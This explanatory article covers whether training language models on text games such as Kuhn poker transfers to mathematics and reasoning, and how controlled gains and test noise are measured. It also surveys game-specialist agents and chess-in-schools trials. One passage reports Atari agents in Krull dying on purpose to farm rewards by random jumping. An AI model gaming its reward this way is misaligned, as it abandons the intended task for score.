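# Transfer from game training to reasoning and planning in language models

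## What transfer from game training means and how it is measured

Game training means having a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, practise text-based games such as noughts and crosses, simplified poker or haggling over goods in order to improve it. Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on a different task. Since 2025 several research groups have reported transfer from games to mathematics and general reasoning, in models whose game practice contained no mathematics. Earlier game-playing programs gave little reason to expect this, since even those that beat every human at chess or Go could do almost nothing else. A computer can score a game automatically, but it is hard to write an answer key for strategic competence, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps, under uncertainty, while others respond. If skill carries over from games, developers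 might use them to teach some of that competence indirectly.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model only on Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck in which each player holds one card and bets on having the higher one. The model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and reasoning rose from 34.0 to 43.4 percent. This gain is surprising because players decide when to bet, call, fold or bluff, and never solve equations or geometry problems.

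### How a model learns from playing

A language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one according to those probabilities. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called the model's weights, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Any later training is called post-training.

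Some post-training methods teach the model to imitate good answers by making the words in them more likely. This is called distillation when another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead makes its own attempts, and a scoring procedure assigns each one a number. Training then updates the weights to make the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

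"Better" here means better than expected. In the usual form of the method, the size and direction of each update depend on R − b, where R is the score of the attempt and b, the baseline, is an estimate of the score the model would normally get. Suppose a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the player who moves first in some game averages +0.4. A win by the first player then updates the weights with a strength of 0.6, and a loss updates them in the opposite direction with a strength of 1.4. For the second player, who averages −0.4, a win has a strength of 1.4 and a loss 0.6. Without the baseline, the model would get credit for the advantage of moving first.

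The update applies to everything the model wrote, including its reasoning trace, the text it produces while working towards a move. A lucky win therefore strengthens bad reasoning along with good. It takes thousands of games for the habits that help the model win to be strengthened more than the others. Any transfer to mathematics must come from such habits, since the moves themselves are useless there.

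*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why games suit the method: the rules determine the result, so a program can compute the score; play generates unlimited training material; and the opponent can improve along with the model. Problems generated by a program can have the first two advantages too, though they lack an opponent. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), for example, provides more than 100 programs that generate unlimited problems in algebra, geometry, logic and other fields and check the answers by rule.

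In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the model. In Liu and colleagues' version, one model plays both sides, with an instruction telling it which player it currently is. On each turn it reads the position, writes a reasoning trace and names a move, and the game program then updates the position and passes the turn. At the end, the winner's text receives a reward of +1 and the loser's −1, or both receive 0 for a draw, and the model is trained on the text from both sides. The games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A model playing a fixed opponent eventually learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, whereas a copy gets better as the model does. For the same reason, the win rate in self-play is a poor measure of progress. Against a copy from 16 training steps earlier, Liu and colleagues' model won 52.3 percent of games near the start of training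 and 50.9 percent near the end.

### Near and far transfer

Near transfer is transfer to a task much like the practised one, such as another board game. Far transfer is transfer to a task that shares little with the practised one on the surface, such as a mathematics problem. The line between them is a matter of judgement. For example, a probability question about drawing cards would be hard to classify.

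Stojanovski and colleagues tested both near and far transfer. They trained a model with three billion weights on a set of games, many of them single-player puzzles, and tested it on a game left out of the training. Its accuracy rose from zero to 3.3 percent on 50 problems, each run three times. In a separate experiment, a model trained only on games improved from 23.8 to 45.6 percent on algebra but fell from 6.5 to 4.3 percent on ARC, a family of visual-pattern puzzles. The far gain in algebra was much larger than the near gain in games. "Near" and "far" describe how alike two tasks look, and they do not predict how much a model will gain.

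The algebra figure also calls for caution, because some of the 21.8 points may come from better-formatted answers, which any training with the same format rule would have produced. Part of the training reward was for putting answers in the required format, and rewards jumped early as the model learned to do so.

### Winning, testing and warming up

It is easy to mistake skill at the practised game for transfer. *Noughts and crosses* rewards a habit of taking the centre square, and the habit is worth nothing in algebra. *Stratagem* (2026) locates the difficulty in the reward: if training scores only who won, nothing separates reasoning that would be useful elsewhere from tricks that work in one game. A model can make great progress at games and none on a given outside test. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, trained a four-billion-weight model on 100 games at once,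 and its average return on fresh instances of those games, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.012 to 0.319. Its accuracy on seven sets of competition mathematics problems was 78.6 percent before and 78.4 after. (On a broader set of reasoning problems the same model did improve.)

Researchers also use games to test models without training them on the games. Creus Castanyer and colleagues compared two models this way on 303 games. Such scores measure a model's current abilities but don't show whether training on the games would change the model, or whether any change would carry over to mathematics.

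A model can also improve within a single session without any change to its weights. If it plays the same game repeatedly and its earlier attempts remain in its context, it can learn from its mistakes, but the improvement disappears when the context is cleared. Transfer from game training concerns improvement that comes from changes to the weights. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) defines the two kinds of improvement separately. A game is "playable in few-shot mode" if the model's best score so far, averaged over several sessions, keeps rising for a set number of attempts. It is playable "in fine-tuning mode" if training on the game strictly increases the model's expected score. The few-shot condition is weaker evidence of learning, because a best-so-far score can never fall and even random guessing will raise it for a while.

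### Transfer gain and its controlled version

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

transfer gain = score after game training − score before game training

Transfer gain is a model's score on a test after game training minus its score on the same test before training. The test must be something other than the practised game. For example, if a hypothetical model answers 40 percent of a mathematics test correctly, practises poker for 400 training steps, and then answers 48 percent correctly, its transfer gain is 8 percentage points.

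Those 8 points show what happened after the poker, and poker may not have caused all of them. The model may have learned to finish its answers, to write at more useful length or to put the result where the marking program looks for it. A control condition deals with this by leaving out the ingredient under test and keeping the rest of the training the same. Suppose a second copy of the model spends 400 steps on word puzzles and reaches 45 percent. Its gain is 5 points, and so:

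controlled gain = gain after game training − gain after other training = 8 − 5 = 3 points

Because both copies start at 40, the starting score cancels, and the controlled gain is 48 − 45. This also avoids a common problem, in which the "before" score is measured under different conditions. On some tests, for example, Liu and colleagues included a few worked examples in the base model's prompt but none in the game-trained model's. That probably favoured the base model and made the gain look smaller, but with a comparison between two trained models there would have been no need to guess.

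The choice of control matters a great deal. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained copies of one model with the same recipe on 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then tested them all on the same 3,100 problems from *Reasoning Gym*. Li and colleagues distilled a stronger model's game play into one copy of a model and its non-game reasoning into another, using the same number of tokens for each.

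| Comparison | Before | After games | After other training | Transfer gain | Controlled gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, against word puzzles | 40.0 | 48.0 | 45.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues, against mathematics | 56.0 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues, against programming | 56.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 7.4 | 4.5 |
| Li and colleagues, against non-game reasoning | 45.5 | 62.5 | 60.8 | 17.0 | 1.7 |

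In Li and colleagues' experiment, non-game text from the same teacher would have produced nine tenths of the gain. The gain can still be real, because good reasoning practice is a demanding control. It tests whether games are better training material than the alternative. If poker improved a model's mathematics exactly as much as mathematics practice did, the controlled gain would be zero, even though the transfer would be remarkable. Testing whether the content of the games matters at all requires a weaker control, such as the same games with wins and losses assigned at random. This matters for the Qwen family of models, which many of the game experiments use, because *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of a related training method, warns that even a random training signal can raise their scores.

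Training runs are also hard to match in length. Creus Castanyer and colleagues matched the number of attempts per update, but a game consists of many turns of up to 4,096 tokens each, while a mathematics problem gets one response of up to 32,768 tokens, so two runs with the same number of updates can differ widely in how much text the model wrote and learned from.

Another precaution is to keep the tested subject out of post-training altogether. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports on a model that was post-trained only on constraint puzzles and then tested on hard mathematics, so mathematics in post-training could not explain a gain. The model had still read mathematics in pretraining, so a gain could come from elicitation, in which training makes a model more often use an ability it already had.

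Transfer gains can also be negative. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one model's score rose while the other's fell. The transfer gain from a game therefore depends on the model, the training run and the test.

The result also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@1 is the share of questions a model answers correctly in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it answers correctly at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10 percent chance of answering a question correctly has a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, of doing so at least once in ten independent attempts. Cheng and colleagues most often saw pass@1 rise after training while pass@1024 fell. Unless labeled otherwise, scores on these tests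 are pass@1, often averaged over repeated attempts.

### The transfer value of one game for another

Hongler and Emil propose a measure that relates what a model gains elsewhere to what it gains at the game it practises. For two games, A and B, and a fixed budget of training on A:

transfer value of A for B = (gain on B after training on A) ÷ (gain on A after training on A)

If practice at A raises the score on A from 20 to 30 and the score on B from 50 to 54, the transfer value from A to B is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. The value from B to A can be different. For example, practice at B might raise the score on B from 50 to 60 but the score on A only from 20 to 21, for a value of 0.1.

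Hongler and Emil tried this on three word games. In "Single Text", the model sees a story and writes a short prefix, sharing no words with it, that makes the story as predictable as possible to a separate judge model. In "Multi Texts", it writes one prefix for three stories. In "Dex Texts", the prefix must make one story more predictable and another less predictable. They trained a separate copy of an eight-billion-parameter model on each game and tested every copy on all three, using 600 stories. Training on "Single Text" improved performance on "Dex Texts" more than training on "Dex Texts" improved performance on "Single Text".

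The same ratio describes far transfer when a mathematics test replaces game B. However, it has no control condition, so it counts any gain from better formatting as transfer. Its size also depends on each game's scoring units. If a model barely improves at the practised game, the ratio becomes enormous or meaningless. This is a real possibility, since Stojanovski and colleagues' model stopped improving early at its games but still gained 21.8 points in algebra. The controlled gain in points is therefore safer for comparing studies.

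### The tests and their noise

A handful of tests recur throughout the research:

- MATH-500 consists of 500 competition-style mathematics problems.
- AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a hard school competition with 30 questions a year; AIME24 is the 2024 set.
- AMC, the American Mathematics Competitions, is the easier stage before AIME, and the AMC23 test has 40 questions.
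- GPQA asks graduate-level science questions, and most studies use its "Diamond" subset.
- MMLU-Pro covers knowledge and reasoning across many academic disciplines.

Liu and colleagues used these tests, counting AIME24 and AIME25 separately, and two more mathematics collections, for a total of eight. Their average weights each test equally, so AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23 make up three eighths of it, although they contain just 100 questions in total.

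Scores on small tests are noisy. On a 30-question AIME, one question is worth 3.3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random draw from all the questions it could have included. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the model's true level, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions. A model that gets 12 of 30 right has p = 0.4 and a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/30) = 0.089, or about 9 points, so the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 22 to 58 percent. Comparing two such scores as if they were independent multiplies the error by √2, so a gain must reach about 25 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. On MATH-500, which has 500 questions, a model at 75 percent has a standard error of only 1.9 points.

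In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that governs which tokens a model draws. Scores on the small tests varied by 5 to 15 points. The researchers recommend averaging at least ten runs. Liu and colleagues averaged 32 runs on AIME and AMC, which makes their figures much more reliable than those from a single run.

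Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises from the particular questions on the test. Averaging repeated runs removes only the prediction noise. In an example of Miller's, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, unlimited repetition removes two thirds of the variance. On a 30-question test, that would reduce the standard error from 9.1 points to 5.3 at best. The choice of questions can noticeably affect scores. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) shows that most models do substantially worse on the AIME papers of 1994 and 2025 than on those of other years.

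When two models take the same test, researchers can pair their results by comparing them question by question, which largely cancels the luck of an easy or hard test. On a programming test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together shrink the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Creus Castanyer and colleagues used both methods for their mathematics tests. On one 30-question competition, the game-trained model scored 5.8 points lower, with a 95 percent interval from −14.2 to +2.5. Over all seven competitions, the interval was −2.5 to +2.2, which rules out a large gain but not a small one.

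The 1.2-point advantage of game training over mathematics practice, measured on 3,100 problems, has an interval of 0.4 to 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of test problems. But the interval describes only one trained copy of the model in each condition, and it doesn't account for chance in reinforcement learning. Training again on the same games and mathematics problems might narrow the gap or reverse it.

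## Why agents built for one game could not use their skill elsewhere

Until recently, most game-playing AI systems were game-specialist agents, which are trained only to play one game or a small set of games and have no language ability. They learn by reinforcement learning, as Liu and colleagues' poker-playing language model did, but they usually start from random weights and are never trained on text. Several of them play better than any human. But when researchers altered the game or switched to another one, little of that skill carried over, and sometimes an agent failed even on a new level of the same game.

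### Small changes to a familiar game

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a standard agent at the time, on their own version of Breakout, then tested it on variants without further training. One variant placed the paddle a few pixels higher, another put a wall in the middle of the screen, and a third moved a group of bricks to a new place whenever the ball hit it. The ball and paddle behaved as before in all of them.

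A3C takes in the screen as a grid of coloured pixels and produces a probability for each action. It averaged 0.6 points per game with the raised paddle, 9.6 with the wall and 6.8 with the moving bricks. The researchers' system, a Schema Network, averaged 41.4, 35.2 and 21.4 in the same three variants. It learns small rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens to a ball when it meets a paddle, and plans by working backwards from a reward to the actions that would produce it. The planning still worked because the rules were the same in every variant.

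These figures don't show how far A3C's score fell, because Kansky and colleagues did not report its score on ordinary Breakout. Its scores also varied widely from game to game, with a standard deviation of 20 points around the average of 0.6. The Schema Network also received a ready-made list of the objects on the screen. When the researchers gave A3C similar information in a second run, its average with the higher paddle rose to 11.1, but its scores on the other two variants hardly improved.

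Another experiment comparing the Schema Network with A3C is easier to interpret, because both systems trained until they stopped improving. Bricks of six colours earned a point and bricks of two colours lost one. During training, the colours appeared in random positions. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and all the bad ones on the other, so a player who had worked out that colour decides the reward would aim for the good side. The Schema Network aimed for that side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference for either side and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 when given the object information.

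### New levels of the same game

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked how much variety an agent needs in training before it can play levels it has never seen. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character must get past obstacles from the far left of a level to a coin at the far right. A program generates a practically endless supply of levels. The researchers trained separate agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and one on an unlimited supply, then tested them all on new levels from the same generator. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so only the variety of their practice differed.

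The table gives the percentage of levels completed, averaged over five training runs, for a simple three-layer network and a deeper one.

| Training levels | Simple network, practised levels | Simple network, new levels | Deeper network, practised levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
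| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both agents completed almost all of them but failed a third of new levels. They had learned something general, but much of their apparent skill was specific to those 100 levels. As the number of training levels grew, the simple network's score on them fell, presumably because it could no longer memorise them all. The deeper network needed far fewer training levels to do well on new ones. The number needed also depended on the game. In a maze game that the same researchers built, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99 percent of those but only 87 percent of new ones, and the gap did not close until the training set reached about 128,000 mazes.

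*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels. Each agent trained on only one game, and in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on ones they had practised.

The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, where an agent had to complete each level to reach the next and any failure ended the attempt. This resembles the usual way of training on Atari games, in which an agent repeatedly meets nearly identical situations. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels and appeared to be making progress. But when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. The result casts doubt on what high Atari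 scores had measured, since an agent could get one by memorising a route that would be of no use in another game.

### From one Atari game to another

Some researchers deliberately tried to transfer skill between games. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained an expert network for each of several Atari games, then trained a single student network to imitate all the experts. In one experiment, the student learned eight games at once, and its average score ranged from 28 percent of the expert's in Seaquest to 288 percent in Atlantis. One network can therefore hold the skills for many games, but that does not mean it can play a game it has never practised.

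To test transfer, Parisotto and colleagues trained larger student networks on 13 games, removed the final layer and used the remaining weights as the starting point for learning seven other games. They compared these networks with ones that started from random weights. After two million frames of practice in Breakout, the pretrained network scored 102 and the one with random starting weights scored 5. The researchers' explanation is that the pretrained network had already learned to find a moving ball from Pong, one of the 13 games, which also requires hitting a ball with a paddle. By ten million frames, the gap had narrowed to 311 against 259.

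Pretraining clearly sped up learning in three of the seven games and helped a little at the start in two more. It had no lasting benefit in Gopher. It slowed learning in Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the collection, where the pretrained network scored 23 after ten million frames, compared with 34 for the one trained from scratch.

Training a network on a new game usually overwrites what it learned from the old one. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) avoided this by freezing the first network and adding a second one, called a column, for the new game. The new column starts from random weights but receives signals from the frozen one, so it can use old features or ignore them. The researchers trained columns on up to three games (Pong, River Raid and Seaquest) and then added one for each of 12 other games. They averaged the score over all of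 training on the new game and reported it as a percentage of the score of a single network trained only on that game, so 100 percent means no benefit.

Eight of the 12 games showed a benefit and two showed harm. The median was between 111 and 116 percent, depending on the number of columns. This modest gain comes from the best three of 25 training runs in each condition. Someone must also specify which game is being played so that the method uses the right column.

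Both studies measured how quickly an agent learned a new game with practice. This is an easier standard than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where the language model was tested on mathematics straight after training on poker.

### One learning method, many separate networks

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used one learning method, with almost identical settings, to train DeepMind's AlphaZero to play chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). They trained a separate copy for each game, starting from random weights, so nothing one copy learned went into the others. The chess copy overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. *Learning to Play* (2026), a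 book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a trained shogi network can't play Go well.

AlphaZero showed that its method was general, but not that one trained network could use its skill in another game, which is what matters for transfer. A method can work on a hundred games even if each of the hundred resulting networks has no skill at the other 99.

The strongest recent specialists have the same limit. Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns an opposing piece's identity only when that piece fights. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) built a Stratego program called Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. It won 15, lost one and drew four of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. Training took 163 million games of self-play and cost less than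 $8,000. An earlier DeepMind program used about 30 times as many games and did not reach the level of the best humans.

Ataraxos has one network that arranges its pieces, another that moves them, and a third that estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before each move, the program samples possible sets of hidden pieces from that estimate, plays out about 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves each, and shifts its choice towards the moves that turned out well. Business and diplomacy also involve hidden information, bluffing and long plans, so one might expect some of this skill to be useful there.

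The Stratego agent built by Sokota and colleagues could not use its skill elsewhere because its networks were designed around that game. The move network receives the board as 455 ten-by-ten grids of numbers, with 32 more for recent moves. One grid, for example, marks which of the player's pieces have ever threatened a piece known to be the Marshal, the highest rank in the game. The researchers even used separate networks for arranging the pieces and moving them, because a single network would have had to handle "two unrelated tasks". For Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, they trained a new set of networks, training the smaller move network for 12 days. They applied the same techniques to the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu, again with new networks. They did not test whether starting from the Stratego networks would have helped with Barrage, so some transfer between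 the two may be possible.

Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, suggests that the system could someday help people make strategic decisions when some information is hidden. Sokota and colleagues say this would be possible only if someone could build a fast, accurate simulator of the problem. Each new application would therefore need a new simulator and new training. Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, got its own specialist agent in the same way. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that trained for seven days on four graphics processors and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

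### Why the skill did not carry over

The most obvious obstacle is that a specialist's inputs and outputs fit only one game. AlphaZero's network can be written as

(p, v) = f(s)

where s is the position on the board, v is the result the network expects, and p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. In chess, an entry in p stands for moving a piece from one square to another. In Go, it stands for placing a stone on a point. A chess network has no output that means "place a stone here", and its inputs describe bishops and pawns. An engineer could replace the first and last layers, but the layers in between would still expect chess.

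In one comparison, Rusu and colleagues took a network trained on one Atari game, froze every layer except the output layer, and trained that layer on a new game. The median result was 21 percent of what a network trained from scratch achieved. The frozen layers hurt performance because they prevented the network from learning what the new game required.

Mismatched inputs and outputs can't be the whole explanation, because the Breakout variants and the new CoinRun levels kept the same screen format and controls as the originals. Another cause is the features a network learns, meaning the patterns its layers respond to. Rusu and colleagues traced which features a network reused when they flipped the picture in Pong. The early layers, which detect things like a moving ball, carried over. The later layer, which turns the positions of the ball and paddle into a decision, had to be largely relearned.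 A person would see at once that it was the same game, but the network's knowledge of what to do depended on where things appeared on the screen.

Specialist agents also lack a medium shared across games, such as language. A person who learns from chess to ask what the opponent is threatening can put that question into words and ask it again in poker. A chess network can represent the idea only in terms of chess positions. A language model reads the rules of poker and an algebra problem in the same vocabulary, processes both with the same weights, and writes out its reasoning for each. A habit such as checking each possibility in turn could therefore affect how it handles both.

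This is a plausible explanation of the difference between the two kinds of system, but none of the specialist experiments tests it directly. Language models are also much larger, and they are trained on a great deal of mathematics before they play any games. The Breakout results offer some indirect evidence. A system that represented the game as objects and rules coped with the variants, so a more general description can help. But A3C did poorly even when researchers added object labels to its input. A shared description apparently helps little unless the system also uses it to learn and plan.

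Reward is another cause, because it often favours shortcuts. An agent that has memorised 100 CoinRun levels completes 99 percent of them, so it can gain almost no more reward by learning to handle obstacles in general. The coin is also always at the far right in training, so an agent that just runs right gets as much reward as one that looks for the coin, and the two would behave differently only if someone moved the coin.

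Parisotto and colleagues saw a more elaborate shortcut in Krull, an Atari game made up of several smaller games. In one of these, the player crosses a spider's web and can earn very high rewards by jumping quickly and mostly at random. Their agents learned to die on purpose in the first small game, run to the web and jump in a corner until the spider ended the attempt. They did this with or without pretraining, which the researchers think is why pretraining made little difference in Krull. The behaviour scored well but involved almost no skill that would help in another game.

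### Agents trained on very many tasks

If narrow training encourages memorisation and shortcuts, much broader training should discourage them. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team tested this in XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them, and reported the results in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). The agents practised about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. Their input included a description of the goal, which was typically something like bringing two coloured objects together or keeping an opponent in sight. The trained agents could make progress in games that the researchers had kept out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag.

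In 2023, DeepMind presented a successor called AdA in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Its memory covered several attempts at the same task. In many of its tasks, the agent had to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. AdA tried things out, remembered what happened and improved within a few attempts, about as fast as human players. Its weights did not change during these attempts. Training had given it a way of exploring, which did carry over to new tasks.

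Both systems avoided some of the obstacles that limited the specialists, because every task used the same inputs and controls and there were far too many tasks to memorise. But the new tasks came from the same generator as the training tasks, or were built from the same objects and physics. This is near transfer, although across an enormous family of related games. An XLand agent cannot attempt a chess position or an algebra problem.

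SIMA 2, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, is built on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and plays commercial video games by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. This interface works across many games, and Gemini lets the agent use language. In games absent from its training, including the survival game ASKA, SIMA 2 completed more tasks than its predecessor, although long tasks with many steps remained difficult. It is hard to tell how much of its success in a new game comes from training on other games, because Gemini's earlier training already covered what an axe or a campfire is for.

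### Chess lessons and schoolchildren

People might seem able to transfer skill from a game to other tasks, since they have language and varied experience. Schools in many countries teach chess partly in the hope of improving children's mathematics. *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet, 2016) combined 24 studies of chess instruction, covering more than 5,000 pupils. On average, pupils who learned chess outperformed the others by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a typical pupil from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The effect on mathematics was slightly larger, at 0.38.

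In almost all of these studies, the comparison pupils continued with their normal lessons while the chess pupils got a new activity, often with an enthusiastic visiting teacher. Novelty, extra attention and the expectation of improvement can raise test scores for a while, whatever the activity. To separate these effects from the effect of chess, researchers need an active control group, which does a different activity that is equally new.

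Sala and Gobet published two such experiments in 2017. In the first, with 233 pupils, one group had 25 hours of chess lessons, another learned draughts and a third did neither. Comparing them with the third group would have shown any benefit that chess and draughts shared. Afterwards the groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount in mathematical problem-solving. The second experiment replaced draughts with Go and also found no significant difference, though with only 52 pupils it could have missed a moderate effect. *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, a review they published the same year, covered training in chess, music and working memory, which is the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Better-designed studies tended to find smaller benefits, and with active control groups the benefit was close to zero.

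The largest trial took place in England. John Jerrim and colleagues evaluated it for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, in *Chess in Schools* (2016). They randomly assigned 100 primary schools, with about 4,000 participating pupils, either to give their nine- and ten-year-olds 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. A year after the lessons ended, the chess pupils did no better in the national mathematics tests, or in reading or science. The trial had no active control group, so the novelty of the lessons could have raised scores, but a year is long enough for that effect to fade. A real but brief improvement in mathematics might have faded too.

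Studies of game-trained language models need the same kind of control. Comparing a game-trained model with the same model before training is like comparing the chess class with a class that carried on as usual, because any improvement could come from extra training in general rather than from the game. A control model trained for just as long on something else corresponds to the draughts class.

Rusu and colleagues had already used a control of this kind with game-playing agents. A progressive network is larger than an ordinary one, so it might learn faster for that reason alone. To check, they built networks whose frozen first column contained random weights. On the altered versions of Pong, these networks reached a median of 131 percent of the ordinary network's score, compared with 169 percent when the first column had learned to play. Nearly half of the apparent transfer therefore came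 from the extra size. On the 12 Atari games, the random column gave no benefit, with a median of 95 percent, so the smaller gain there seems to have come from earlier practice.

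## Self-play on small text games and its effect on mathematics

Liu and colleagues' experiment with Kuhn poker is part of a larger study called SPIRAL, which they first released in June 2025 and revised for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They trained several language models by self-play on up to three small games, then tested them on mathematics, science and general knowledge. An earlier group had tried self-play on a word game, and their difficulties help explain how SPIRAL works.

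### A word game as forerunner

Adversarial Taboo is a conversation game between an attacker, who knows a target word, and a defender, who doesn't. The attacker tries to get the defender to say the word without realising it, but may not say it first. The defender tries to work out the word and can announce a guess at any point, winning if the guess is correct and losing if it is wrong. If the turns run out first, the game is a tie. A program can find the winner just by searching the defender's text for the word.

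Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, used this game to train two open models, LLaMA-2-7B and Baichuan-2-13B, with a method they called SPAG. At first the models could not reliably follow the rules, so they began by imitating the winner's side of games that GPT-4 had played against itself. They then went through three rounds of self-play. In each round, a copy of the model played one game for each of about 50,000 common words, and the model then trained on the winners' text. Cheng and colleagues discarded the losers' text because training on negative scores could make learning unstable and damage the model's general language ability. They also mixed in ordinary instructions and answers to keep the model from becoming good only at Taboo.

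On eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, LLaMA's geometric mean score rose from 49.17 to 52.58 and Baichuan's from 54.21 to 56.75. None of the eight was a dedicated mathematics test.

Much of the gain came from other parts of the training. Imitating GPT-4's games had already raised LLaMA to 50.22. Cheng and colleagues then continued training that model on ordinary instructions, and it reached 51.20. One round of self-play instead brought it to 51.69, about half a point higher. The advantage grew to 1.4 points after the third round, but three rounds also involve more training.

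Cheng and colleagues also tried two cooperative guessing games, Twenty Questions and Guess My City. After imitation and self-play on these, LLaMA scored 47.79 and 48.78, both below its starting score. They take this as a sign that competition matters. But the cooperative games also covered far fewer topics, and in Twenty Questions the score fell during the imitation stage, to 46.43, then partly recovered during self-play.

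### The three games

SPIRAL uses noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a trading game called Simple Negotiation. All three are small enough that a few lines of text give the model the whole position.

Noughts and crosses is played on a three-by-three grid, and the first player to get three marks in a row wins. Nothing is hidden or left to chance. A good player looks ahead for a fork, a move that creates two threats at once, because the opponent can block only one.

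In Simple Negotiation, each player holds a stock of goods such as wheat, wood and gold, and the two value them differently. They take turns proposing, accepting and rejecting trades, and each tries to end up with the more valuable holdings. Suppose Ann values wheat at 5 and wood at 15, while Ben values wheat at 15 and wood at 5. If Ann swaps one wheat for one of Ben's wood, each gains 10. If she gives two wheat for the wood, she gains 5 and Ben gains 25. Both players gain from either trade, but the training reward is zero-sum, so one player can win only if the other loses. A model therefore learns to do better than its opponent, which is only part of negotiating well.

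Kuhn poker has three cards: a jack, a queen and a king, in rising order. Each player puts one chip in the pot and takes one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player can check, which means passing without a bet, or bet one more chip. If the first player checks, the second has the same choice. After either player bets, the other must call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot. If neither folds, the higher card wins. A training game lasts several hands.

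Suppose a player holds the jack and the opponent bets. The expected value of a decision is its average result if the same situation came up many times. Every other card beats a jack, so calling loses both the original chip and the one added to call, while folding loses only the first:

expected value of calling = (0 × 2) − (1 × 2) = −2

expected value of folding = −1

Folding is better. One of the reasoning traces that Liu and colleagues collected from their poker-trained model contains almost exactly this sum.

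A queen is harder to play, because the opponent may have bet with a king or may be bluffing with a jack. If P is the probability of a bluff, then:

expected value of calling = 2P − 2(1 − P) = 4P − 2

This is better than −1 whenever P is more than a quarter. An opponent who always bets a king and bets a jack half the time bluffs in one bet out of three, so the player should call. If the opponent bets a jack only one time in five, one bet in six is a bluff and the player should fold. The right decision depends on the opponent's habits, which keep changing in self-play.

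A model makes better decisions in poker if it multiplies probabilities by payoffs, so the game is a little closer to mathematics than it first appears. Noughts and crosses doesn't reward this kind of arithmetic, so its effect on mathematics scores is in some ways more surprising.
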